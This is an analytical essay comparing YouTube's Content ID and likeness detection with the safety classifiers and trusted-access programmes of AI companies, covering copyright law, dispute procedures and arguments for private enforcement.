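# Private enforcement systems as working rules: YouTube's Content ID and the safety systems of AI companies

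## How Content ID works and why it was built

A private enforcement system is a company's own system for detecting and acting on conduct that the law also covers, or might be expected to cover. The best documented is Content ID, software that YouTube, Google's video site, has used since 2007 to find copyrighted music and film in the videos people upload. When the software finds a match, it makes a claim that the upload contains a particular rights holder's work. A claim can block the video, redirect its advertising revenue or only count its views. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) puts the volume at more than 2.5 billion claims a year. AI companies have more recently built enforcement systems that control who may use which of a model's abilities, and far less is known about how these behave.

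In May 2019 New York University's law school held a panel on how experts prove in court that one song copies another, and Content ID matched song clips in the recording when it went up on YouTube. The speakers had played the short clips to explain their methods. They were the musicologists from the two sides of the "Blurred Lines" lawsuit, in which Marvin Gaye's estate accused Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams of infringing one of his songs. The Engelberg Center (2020), the institute at the school which organised the panel, disputed the claims by citing fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission depending on its purpose, extent and effect. Universal Music Group rejected the dispute for several of the songs.

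The centre could have kept contesting the claims, but its staff hesitated after reading the rules. Losing at the next stage would bring a copyright strike, and three strikes could close the law school's whole YouTube account. Four claims remained against the one video, and nobody at the centre could find out whether losing would mean one strike or four, although some of them had run takedown operations for large platforms. They wrote to YouTube through private contacts, got no answer to the question, and learned some weeks later that the claims were gone.

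As in most such cases, no court ever considered whether the panel's use of the clips was lawful. A private system becomes a working rule when it settles nearly every case before a judge could see it, and uploaders dispute only about one in two hundred Content ID claims. Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, compares this with older media. Broadcasters and publishers also decided privately what to release, often timidly, but they relied on their lawyers' advice about what copyright law allowed. After the Supreme Court held that commercial parody could be fair use, television networks became more willing to air comedy that used other people's footage. Sag argues that copyright law has less influence on these decisions online, where whether a video stays up depends more on the platform's legal protection from liability, and on private deals made around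 that protection, than on whether the video infringes.

### What section 512 requires

Section 512 of US copyright law, which Congress enacted in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), creates several safe harbours, which protect a company from liability as long as it meets certain conditions. The one that matters for YouTube covers material stored at a user's direction. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a site that stores such material owes no damages for its users' infringements if it does not know of the infringing material or of facts that make the infringement apparent, or if it removes the material quickly once it knows. The site must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also name an agent to receive complaints and adopt a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".

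Most day-to-day enforcement happens through notice and takedown. A rights holder sends the site's agent a written notice that identifies the work and the offending material, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the owner. The site then removes the material. The uploader can answer with a counter-notice. In it, they swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give their name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Unless the rights holder sues, the site must restore the material 10 to 14 business days later to keep its protection against a complaint from the uploader.

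This delay can do harm. In 2008, YouTube took down several of John McCain's presidential campaign advertisements after doubtful copyright claims over snippets of debate footage. Sag recounts that the campaign had a strong fair use argument but nowhere to make it, and could only sit out the waiting period as the election approached.

The statute gives sites an incentive to remove material, because a site that takes down lawful material in good faith is largely immune from suit, while one that ignores a valid notice risks losing the safe harbour. But it leaves rights holders to search for infringements. Under section 512(m), protection does not depend on a site "monitoring its service or affirmatively seeking facts indicating infringing activity". The one exception is for "standard technical measures", which are tools for identifying works that owners and service providers have developed together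 in an open, multi-industry process and that anyone can obtain on reasonable terms, so a filter that one company builds for itself does not qualify.

### Viacom's lawsuit and the 2007 launch

YouTube opened in 2005 and for a while relied on takedown alone. Emails that later surfaced in court show that co-founder Steve Chen wanted to leave up a CNN clip of the space shuttle. He expected that if anyone at CNN objected, a legal letter would arrive after a couple of weeks and YouTube would then remove the clip. By March 2006, co-founder Jawed Karim had argued in a report that YouTube had no legal duty to monitor but "would benefit from preemptively removing content that is blatantly illegal".

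Google bought YouTube in November 2006 for $1.65 billion, which gave rights holders a much richer company to sue. Record labels were already threatening to sue. In February 2007, according to Dilanchian's *Beware of Google bearing copyright tips*, Google licensed software from Audible Magic to filter music on the site. On 13 March the media conglomerate Viacom sued. It demanded more than $1 billion and accused YouTube of "massive intentional copyright infringement", as InternetNews' *Can Google's Video ID System Secure YouTube?* reported. On 15 October, YouTube released a test version of its own matching tool for video, the beginning of Content ID.

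Arnórsson and colleagues attribute the system to this legal pressure, and the order of events supports them, although music filtering began before Viacom sued. The suit added pressure to a negotiation that the labels had started. Google was careful never to concede that it had to provide a filter. The product manager, David King, wrote that the tool "goes above and beyond our legal responsibilities", in a post quoted in ABC News' *Google Testing YouTube Antipiracy System*. Unlike takedown, the tool also let a rights holder leave an infringing video up and earn money from it.

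In October 2007, Computerworld's *Viacom chief jabs Google's antipiracy effort* reported that Viacom's chief executive, Philippe Dauman, objected to YouTube's proprietary system and wanted a common industry standard instead. The difference mattered legally because an open standard might have counted as one of the "standard technical measures" that section 512 obliges platforms to accommodate. With its own system, YouTube could set the conditions for joining.

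The courts took years to rule on what the statute required. A district judge found for YouTube in 2010. On appeal, the Second Circuit agreed with him in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012) on the central point, that a platform loses the safe harbour through knowledge of specific infringements, not through general awareness that infringement is common. The court reasoned that a duty to remove something quickly makes sense only if the platform knows which item to remove. Viacom had plenty of evidence of general awareness, including surveys in which YouTube's own employees estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of all streams contained copyrighted material.

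YouTube's victory was only partial. The judges sent the case back because they thought the founders' emails might persuade a jury that the company had known about particular clips. They also held that a platform cannot protect itself by wilful blindness, which means being aware that a specific infringement is highly probable and consciously avoiding confirming it. They rejected the district judge's reading of "right and ability to control", but agreed that control requires something more than the power to delete a video.

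Other plaintiffs, including the English Premier League, had complained that YouTube gave its identification tools only to chosen partners. The court answered that a company with no duty to monitor does not lose its safe harbour by restricting access to its monitoring tools. In 2013 the district judge ruled for YouTube again on every remaining question, according to the summary in Midpage's *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube* (2013). Content ID was then more than five years old. US law had not required YouTube to build it and let YouTube decide who could use it.

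### From reference file to claim

A rights holder first gives YouTube a reference file, which is an audio or video recording. The rights holder also creates a database entry for it, which YouTube calls an asset and which represents one piece of intellectual property. A pop song usually needs at least two assets, because a label typically owns the recording and a publisher owns the composition. According to YouTube's *Content ID for music partners*, the asset for a sound recording is linked to one or more shares in a composition. The owner of each right lists the countries where it holds that right and specifies what YouTube should do there when it finds a match.

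The party that stands to gain from a claim supplies all of this information. Arnórsson and colleagues note that YouTube does not ask when a copyright expires, so the former owner must update the entry when a work enters the public domain. If the former owner does not, the main way to correct the mistake is for an uploader to dispute a claim.

Software then reduces every new upload to a fingerprint, a compact numerical summary of its sound or images, and compares it with the fingerprints of the reference files. For music, a patent by Google employees describes two stages. The first, Audio ID, compares acoustic features to find the same recording. If it finds no match, the second, Melody ID, compares the tune, so it can recognise a composition in a cover version that uses none of the original recording. One upload can receive several claims, for example from a label for the recording and from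 a publisher for the composition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that an old video can also receive a new claim when someone adds a reference file or YouTube changes the algorithm.

A match triggers the action that the rights holder chose in advance. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* lists three options: block the video, monetise it by running advertisements and collecting the revenue (sometimes sharing it with the uploader), or track its viewing figures. The choice can differ by country, so the same video may earn money for a label in one place and be unavailable in another. Monetising is the usual choice for music. Across the site, more than 90 per cent of copyright enforcement ends in monetisation instead of removal, according to Arnórsson and colleagues. If a Short (one of YouTube's brief vertical videos) runs between one and three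 minutes, any active claim blocks it, whatever the rights holder chose.

People play almost no part up to this point. According to EFF, 98 per cent of claims are automatic. Selected rights holders make the rest, using a tool that lets them claim videos the software missed. Nobody checks whether the uploader has a licence, and EFF describes creators who received claims even though they had paid for the music.

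Such a system can make a false positive, where it flags something it should have left alone, or a false negative, where it misses something it should have flagged. Whether a result counts as an error depends on the standard applied. Arnórsson and colleagues distinguish matching accuracy, how often the system identifies the right work, from enforcement accuracy, how well its flags agree with what the law allows. Content ID correctly identified the songs in the law school's video, so its matches were accurate. But if the centre was right about fair use, the claims were false positives by the enforcement standard, and better fingerprinting would not have prevented them.

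### The dispute ladder

An uploader who accepts a claim can leave it in place, or cut, mute or replace the claimed segment. To contest the claim, the uploader first files a dispute. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the rights holder then has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it, or go straight to a formal removal request. If the rights holder does nothing, the claim expires.

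If the rights holder reinstates the claim, the uploader may appeal, sometimes only after a one-time verification. The rights holder then has seven days to respond, down from 30, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube cuts Content ID appeal period from 30 days to seven*. If a claim has blocked the video altogether, the uploader can skip the dispute and appeal immediately, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*.

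A rights holder who still insists on the claim must file a copyright removal request, which brings the case under the section 512 procedure. If the request is valid, YouTube takes the video down and gives the channel a strike. After three strikes within 90 days, YouTube terminates the account and removes all its videos. The uploader's last resort is a counter-notice, which gives the rights holder 10 US business days to show that it has gone to court. If it doesn't, YouTube may put the video back. If both sides use all the time they have, the full process takes about seven or eight weeks, or around half that for a blocked video whose uploader goes directly to appeal.

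The rights holder judges both the dispute and the appeal. YouTube says it cannot determine who owns a work, what the parties have licensed or whether an exception such as fair use applies. That is a fair description of what a platform can know about private contracts, but it means no neutral person considers the question on which the law school and Universal disagreed until someone files a lawsuit.

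YouTube has since answered the question that stopped the law school, saying that a video can receive several removal requests but only one strike at a time. An account with many disputed videos still faces the same threat as before. Even a first dispute can lead to a strike, because a rights holder may file a removal request at any stage. EFF argues that fear of strikes, more than the merits of the claims, explains why so few creators dispute them.

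If both sides want to earn from the video, advertisements keep running during the dispute and YouTube holds the revenue for the eventual winner. Under an earlier rule, disputed videos earned nothing for anyone. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, YouTube holds revenue from the first day only if the uploader disputes the claim within five days. If the uploader disputes later, YouTube holds only what the video earns from then on. Many videos draw much of their audience early, so a creator who takes a week to seek advice may win the dispute and still lose a good part of the income.

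The ladder also changes the uploader's legal position. Under section 512, a rights holder must sign a notice, with a declaration under penalty of perjury, before material is removed, and the uploader can reply at once with a counter-notice that starts the statutory period for restoring it. This right of reply applies only to material removed because of a formal notice, and a Content ID block involves none. The uploader must therefore go through one or two rounds decided by the rights holder, and accept a strike, to reach the procedure that Congress designed as the starting point.

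### Doing more than the law requires

Lawyers use the term DMCA-plus for enforcement that a platform agrees to carry out beyond what the Act requires. Bridy, in *Copyright's Digital Deputies*, divides it into two types. In the first, which includes Content ID, a company covered by the safe harbours does more than it must to keep its protection. In the second, a company outside the safe harbours cooperates with rights holders even though it would not be liable for its customers' infringements. Bridy calls both types "nominally voluntary" because they respond to persistent demands from the copyright industries. She is concerned that platforms and rights holders negotiate what to remove and which sanctions to impose without the users who will live under those terms.

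Sag gives more weight to the bargain's benefits. Automated matching may reduce the harm from infringement, and it may let platforms be more open to some kinds of user content, because a rights holder earning money from a fan's video has less reason to want it removed. He thinks these gains cannot be measured on the same scale as the loss of lawful speech. He also warns that the software's design encodes policy choices made by platforms and rights holders, so private interests come to set the terms on which people take part online.

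On the day YouTube launched its filter in 2007, Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, warned that the filter "absolutely raises the bar" for every other company that carries copyrighted works. Arnórsson and colleagues write that TikTok and Meta, for Facebook and Instagram, have since adopted systems that resemble Content ID. The European Union has made filtering one of the conditions for the legal protection it offers platforms.

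The gap between what US law requires of platforms and what they do has recently grown. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court threw out a $1 billion verdict against an internet provider that had kept serving customers whom rights holders had repeatedly accused of piracy. The Court held that a company is liable for contributing to others' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that the safe harbours are optional, so a company with little liability to fear has little reason to meet their conditions. Justice Sotomayor likewise wrote in a separate opinion that the majority "consigns" the safe harbour "to obsolescence". The law firm Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales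 Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) reads the ruling as covering social media and content platforms too.

YouTube is probably more exposed to liability than an internet provider. The Court did not change a separate doctrine, vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it could have stopped, and YouTube sells advertising on individual videos. Fear of lawsuits is also no longer the only reason to keep Content ID. YouTube had paid rights holders more than $12 billion through the system by 2024, and neither side has an obvious reason to end the arrangement.

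## The safety systems AI companies run themselves

Content ID checks uploads against recordings that rights holders have supplied, but an AI company has no comparable library of forbidden requests. It has to recognise a dangerous request before its model finishes answering, even if nobody has used that wording before. Its main tool is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous.

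Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both published fairly detailed accounts of their systems. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November. Customers can therefore do different things with the same model, depending on which rules Anthropic applies to them.

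Classifiers are one layer among several. Anthropic trains the model to behave safely, controls who gets access and monitors use after the fact. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* also describes usage policies and tests for harmful outputs. Users can sometimes tell the layers apart, because a model trained to decline a request declines in its reply, while a classifier works from outside the model and can stop or redirect the request whatever the model would have answered.

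### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request to Fable 5, along with everything else the model reads: files, web search results, saved memory and material from connected services. A harmless question can therefore be flagged because of something the user didn't write in an attached document.

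The classifiers screen for four subjects. The first is offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware or attack tools. The second is biology with both beneficial and harmful uses, including virology, toxicology and drug design. The third is distillation, the use of one model's output to train another, particularly attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. The fourth is a narrow set of tasks in frontier model development, such as designing AI chips, work that Anthropic's competitors also do.

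The tester's request concerns offensive cybersecurity, so Claude will probably fall back to a less capable model, which answers in the same conversation. Cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to the newer Opus 5. The tester sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The less capable model has its own classifiers and may also block the request. If the tester has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Developers whose programs send requests to Claude through the API get a fallback only if they have set one up.

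Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that on Opus 5 and 5.5, the company blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of passing them to a second model. When a classifier stops a request before the model has produced any output, Anthropic still charges for it if the flag concerned biology, distillation or frontier model development, but not if it concerned cybersecurity. A biologist whose legitimate question is flagged by mistake therefore has to pay. Anthropic says it charges because this disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and because those three classifiers produce the fewest false positives.

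OpenAI's system relies more on the account's history. OpenAI describes an additional automated check on some cybersecurity and biology requests to its GPT-5.6 models. The user sees a message that the check may take time, and may be able to retry on a faster, weaker model. If the check blocks the answer, the user learns only that the content cannot be shown. After many potentially risky requests, the checks may temporarily run on everything the account sends to the larger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. New risky activity extends this period.

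Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may suspend a business's API access to a model when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the business has given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend one user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. A suspension is closer to a YouTube strike than to a Content ID claim, because it affects much more than the item that caused it.

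An organisation that cannot wait out the seven-day suspension can ask OpenAI's support staff to restore access. For a single blocked request, both companies mainly offer a feedback button, although OpenAI also invites users to contact support about repeated mistakes. Feedback may improve the classifier later, but it doesn't lead to a review of the blocked request. The companies also tell users little about how their safety systems reach decisions. Anthropic, for instance, says that it factors "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards for Opus, but its help page doesn't explain what they are.

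### How Anthropic sets the boundary

Anthropic trains its biology classifier on data produced from a document it calls a constitution, a set of rules for telling content it wants to block from content it wants to allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised the document that summer. Staff rewrote the rules with detailed exceptions for benign uses and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. Because the classifier applies what it learned from the training data rather than the written rules themselves, it can get a case wrong even where the rules are clear.

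Harmful requests about biology are hard to separate from legitimate ones. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work might look much like a request for help with a poison, and Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to disguise harmful requests as legitimate ones.

The company handles this uncertainty with a safety margin. It sets the classifier to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. At launch the margin was so wide that Fable 5 answered almost no biology questions. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. The August revision narrowed the margin and, in the company's tests, cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 could then interpret a patient's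 lab results, but Anthropic still considered it unusable for professional biology research.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published a more detailed map. It did so when Fable 5 returned to the market around the start of July, after what Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes as US export controls prompted by a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic divides requests into four classes:

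- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), are daily work for security professionals. Fable 5 blocks these too.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, mostly serve defence. Anthropic expects to allow many but still blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
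- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing security updates, should pass. Any block is likely to be a false positive.

Part of this boundary depends on what other widely available models can do. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software weaknesses that those models cannot find, but regards the same search as low-risk once they can. A competitor's release can therefore change how a request is classified. Copyright has no close equivalent, since copying a song does not become legal because other sites already carry it.

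The safety margin also differs from overblocking in copyright because Anthropic chooses its size. Section 512 gives platforms a reason to remove too much, but nobody decides how much. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. Many of the resulting blocks stop content that isn't actually dangerous, but the company intended this, so a better classifier would reduce them only if Anthropic then decided to narrow the margin.

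### Trusted access

The difference between a legitimate penetration test and a break-in is often who is doing it and whether the system's owner has agreed. A classifier that reads only the request cannot determine either, just as Content ID cannot detect whether an uploader has a licence. Both AI companies have responded with trusted access, which loosens safeguards for people and organisations they have vetted.

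In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which began with a chosen group of organisations. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) calls the project an "urgent attempt" to use the company's new Mythos Preview model for defence. By June the project had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

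Others can apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply for it with a government photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie. Red Team Access, for penetration testers, is open only to organisations and covers up to 75 users per organisation. Applicants need evidence such as an industry accreditation or professional certifications. A small testing firm without an accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers.

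Specialized Access is for authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for this tier, but existing Glasswing members move into it without new approval for current models. Some uses, including extortion and election interference, are prohibited in every tier. Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

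An applicant can be rejected for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

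Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. It gives verified organisations access to the company's most capable models for internal research, with safeguards that permit more biological work.

OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber, part of its Daybreak products. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes its purpose as equipping trusted defenders before attackers deploy similar abilities at scale. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for cybersecurity, and only organisations can apply for it. OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on its newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for Blue users and relaxes them only for Red. Paying for a contract does not guarantee admission to either tier.

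OpenAI requires individuals who want Blue access to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. If the identity check fails, the applicant may get another attempt. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. In one case, after a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee that they would regain access.

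YouTube also vets the rights holders it admits to Content ID, but admission gives them power over other people's videos, whereas a trusted access programme lifts restrictions on the member's own work. Wrongly rejecting a defender leaves them without the tool, while wrongly approving an applicant may harm strangers.

### Who decides when a model needs these protections

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on what protections it will apply to models with certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. Under the version published in April 2025, OpenAI would rate a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and promised to have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it could open new routes to severe harm, and promised safeguards during development as well. An internal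 group of safety staff reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

OpenAI rates its specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and the later GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. Its API applies extra automated safeguards to models with either rating. Every organisation in Daybreak Red can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval and accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered.

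Anthropic fits its safeguards to each model's abilities. Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back to a weaker model, because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to serious risk. The company found Opus 5.5 more capable and gave it classifiers similar to Fable's. A researcher who switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could therefore find that the new model declined questions Opus 5 had answered.

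In these cases the company that sells the model also decides how dangerous it is. It knows the model better than anyone else and can test it before release. But a higher danger rating brings more work and more frustrated customers, so the company has an incentive to rate the danger lower. A rights holder judging a dispute over its own Content ID claim has a similar conflict of interest, though in copyright, at least, a court can eventually rule on whether the uploader infringed.

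### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube has extended the design of Content ID from copyrighted works to people. Its likeness detection tool searches new uploads for AI-made or altered versions of a person's face. YouTube announced the project with the talent agency CAA in December 2024 and opened the tool to creators in its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the tool covered creators aged 18 and over, though not in every country. *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (YouTube, 2026) says that the tool "works similarly to Content ID" and that celebrities can use it without a channel.

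A person enrols by submitting a government ID and a short selfie video. YouTube turns the video into a template, a mathematical representation of the face, and scans each new upload once for a match, but does not scan older videos. It later added voice, which *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes as an extra layer to make matching more accurate. On 4 December 2026 YouTube began to introduce a tool that detects AI imitations of an artist's singing. *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) presents the tool as an extension of the thinking behind Content ID.

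The resemblance to Content ID is strongest in the detection. A match goes into a queue for the enrolled person, who can leave the video up or ask YouTube to remove it under its privacy rules. YouTube decides each request itself, considering whether the video is parody or satire, whereas with Content ID it leaves the corresponding judgement about fair use to the rights holder. The tool may also flag genuine footage of the person, which YouTube will not remove on privacy grounds.

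By August 2026 a complaint could also produce a likeness claim that blocks the video. PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* lists the grounds on which an uploader can dispute one: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; AI did not make or alter it; or the person does not appear in it. Labelling the video as AI-made is not a defence. A likeness claim brings no strike, so disputing one is less risky than disputing a copyright claim. But the two sides cannot share revenue, which is how most Content ID cases are settled. When YouTube announced the four grounds, it gave no timetable for reviewing disputes and did not say whether a person would look at each one.

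### How the systems compare

Content ID and likeness detection both involve someone who wants a particular video removed or wants to be paid for it. When an AI company blocks a request, the only parties are the company and the user. The people whom an attack might harm do not know about the request, so they cannot complain if the classifier misses it. Outsiders do not routinely see the exchange either. When a video is blocked, the claimant and the uploader both know what happened. With Content ID, YouTube emails the uploader and names the claimant, according to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*.

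| System | Who writes the rule | What it matches | Who is told | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID | YouTube sets the options; the rights holder supplies the reference file and picks the action | Registered recordings and tunes | The uploader, by email | The uploader; the rights holder decides first, and a court can decide last |
| Claude Fable's classifiers | Anthropic | Requests, answers and other material on four subjects | The user, through a notice | The user can send feedback |
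| OpenAI's cyber safeguards | OpenAI | Suspicious requests and patterns of activity | The user or API customer, through a message or error code | The user or customer can contact support |
| Trusted access | Anthropic or OpenAI | Identity, type of work and security measures; the US government helps review Anthropic's top tier | The applicant | Anthropic's applicants can reapply after seven days; OpenAI's may get another attempt |
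| YouTube's likeness detection | YouTube | AI versions of an enrolled person's face or voice | The enrolled person; the uploader if a claim follows | The uploader, on four grounds |

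## The case for leaving enforcement to private systems

People who favour private enforcement usually start by arguing that a public body would do the same job badly. They say courts and agencies could not handle the number of decisions, know less about the technology than the company that runs it, and take years to change a rule. They add that a private system can leave both sides better off than strict enforcement of the law would.

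### Scale, knowledge and speed

YouTube made this case in December 2020 at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on private agreements and piracy. In *Written Testimony of Katherine Oyama*, Oyama (2020), the company's global director of business public policy, reported that users uploaded more than 500 hours of video every minute. At that rate, watching each day's uploads once would take 90,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and they would also need to know who owned every song and clip.

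Disputes over Content ID claims would alone overwhelm a court. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports 12.8 million disputes that year, or about 35,000 a day. Only 10,698 claims reached the counter-notice stage, and fewer than 1 per cent of those led to a lawsuit.

These numbers are a good argument for using software and for settling most cases out of court, but they are less useful for deciding who should write the rules that the software applies. Content ID also creates much of the volume, since many rights holders would never have sent a formal notice about a few seconds of music in a home video.

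One argument for leaving enforcement to YouTube is that it sees things an outsider would not. Uploaders trying to evade Content ID shift the pitch of a song, mirror the picture or put a frame around it. YouTube has to catch these tricks without also catching works that are merely similar, and says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools. As evidence that its system does this well, it reports that uploaders disputed 0.42 per cent of automatic claims from the second half of 2023, against 0.97 per cent of the claims that rights holders made by hand. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because rights holders use the manual tool on videos the software missed. Some of these contain only a short snippet of a work, and their uploaders are more likely to have grounds for a dispute.

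YouTube also lacks the knowledge to decide difficult legal questions. In *Questions for the Record*, a set of written answers to the senators, Oyama conceded that no existing matching technology can apply the four-factor test for fair use. AI companies face a similar limit because they often cannot tell who is asking or why.

The clearest advantage of private systems is speed. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier within weeks, and YouTube sped up its dispute process in September 2022 without anyone having to amend a statute. Oyama told the senators that platforms need to "innovate in real time with rightsholders", which "counsels against governmental pressure for standardization". But a company can make a rule worse just as quickly, and it does not have to consult the people affected.

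### Gains for both sides

Since Content ID lets rights holders earn money from a fan's video, they usually leave it online. In *Continuing to create value while fighting piracy*, Google described the music industry as "opting to leave the content up" for more than 95 per cent of its claims. Oyama's example was Billie Eilish's "Bad Guy". Fans uploaded thousands of cover versions, which strict enforcement might have removed, and the song's owners earned revenue from covers in more than 140 countries.

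YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) describes the result as an ecosystem that "balances the needs of creators, rightsholders, and viewers". This claim is most plausible when the uploader had no right to use the music. An uploader who used the music lawfully gains nothing from an arrangement that keeps the video online and gives its revenue to someone else.

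YouTube defends its restrictions on who can use Content ID as part of the same balance. Claims are automatic, so one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. The company therefore admits only rights holders who need the system and can manage it, and offers everyone else simpler tools. YouTube reports that attempted abuse was more than ten times as common through its public web form as through its limited-access removal tools.

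Google does not want the law to require the filtering it does voluntarily. In a letter to senators, Google (2021) opposed "notice and staydown", a rule that would oblige platforms to stop removed material from returning, because it would require automated filtering, which Google argued often conflicts with fair use. Google already filters every upload to YouTube, which makes this objection odd. Its best answer is probably that its own filter usually redirects revenue and leaves the video up, whereas a legal duty would favour blocking. A general duty might also cover services where filtering makes little sense. Google mentions Search, which does not have a copy of every media file it indexes, and Gmail, where matching would mean scanning private messages.

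### Releasing a model sooner

Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find anywhere else, so it blocked almost all of biology at launch. It defends this wide safety margin by arguing that people in every other field could use the model without waiting for a more precise classifier.

The reasoning depends on wrongly blocking a request being less harmful than wrongly answering one. A student whose question falls back to a weaker model gets a somewhat worse answer, and Anthropic can correct the classifier later, but nobody can take back help with a weapon. A crude filter that blocks too much may therefore be better than a precise one that arrives months late. The stakes in copyright are more even, since the owner of a missed song loses some money and the maker of a wrongly blocked video loses some money or an audience.

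This is a good argument for broad blocking over delay, provided the classifier stops the dangerous requests. If it misses many of them, an early release only makes the danger arrive sooner. It is a weaker argument for leaving the decision to Anthropic. The company measured the danger, chose the release date and decided that biologists should bear most of the burden, but a regulator with the same test results might have made the same choice. Anthropic's defenders would have to add that a regulator would not have understood the results in time, or known how quickly the classifier could improve, and those are again arguments about knowledge and speed.

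### Open standards as a "second-best"

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025), two legal researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, offer a fuller defence of private rules for AI. They want to govern AI mainly through standards, which are agreed specifications for how a technology should behave or how a firm should manage it. Standards bodies usually draft these by consensus, meaning general agreement after a real attempt to resolve objections, and companies choose whether to adopt them. Mueller and Yoo favour bodies open to academics and civil society groups as well as companies.

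Mueller and Yoo do not call private standards ideal. An ideal system would be democratically accountable, expert, quick and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict, since public consultation takes time and the people with the most expertise often have interests of their own. Mueller and Yoo draw on the economist Harold Demsetz's warning against the "nirvana" fallacy, the mistake of rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. They compare private standards mainly with government regulation as it exists, and conclude that private standards are the better "second-best".

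One reason to leave enforcement to private systems is that private standards compete. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. If a regulator had required Bluetooth, everyone would have had to use the slower standard with the shorter range. Standards bodies can also draw on the people who build AI systems. Government agencies struggle to hire these people when salaries for new AI PhDs can reach $800,000. And a company can follow one standard in many countries, while a statute usually applies only in the country that passed it.

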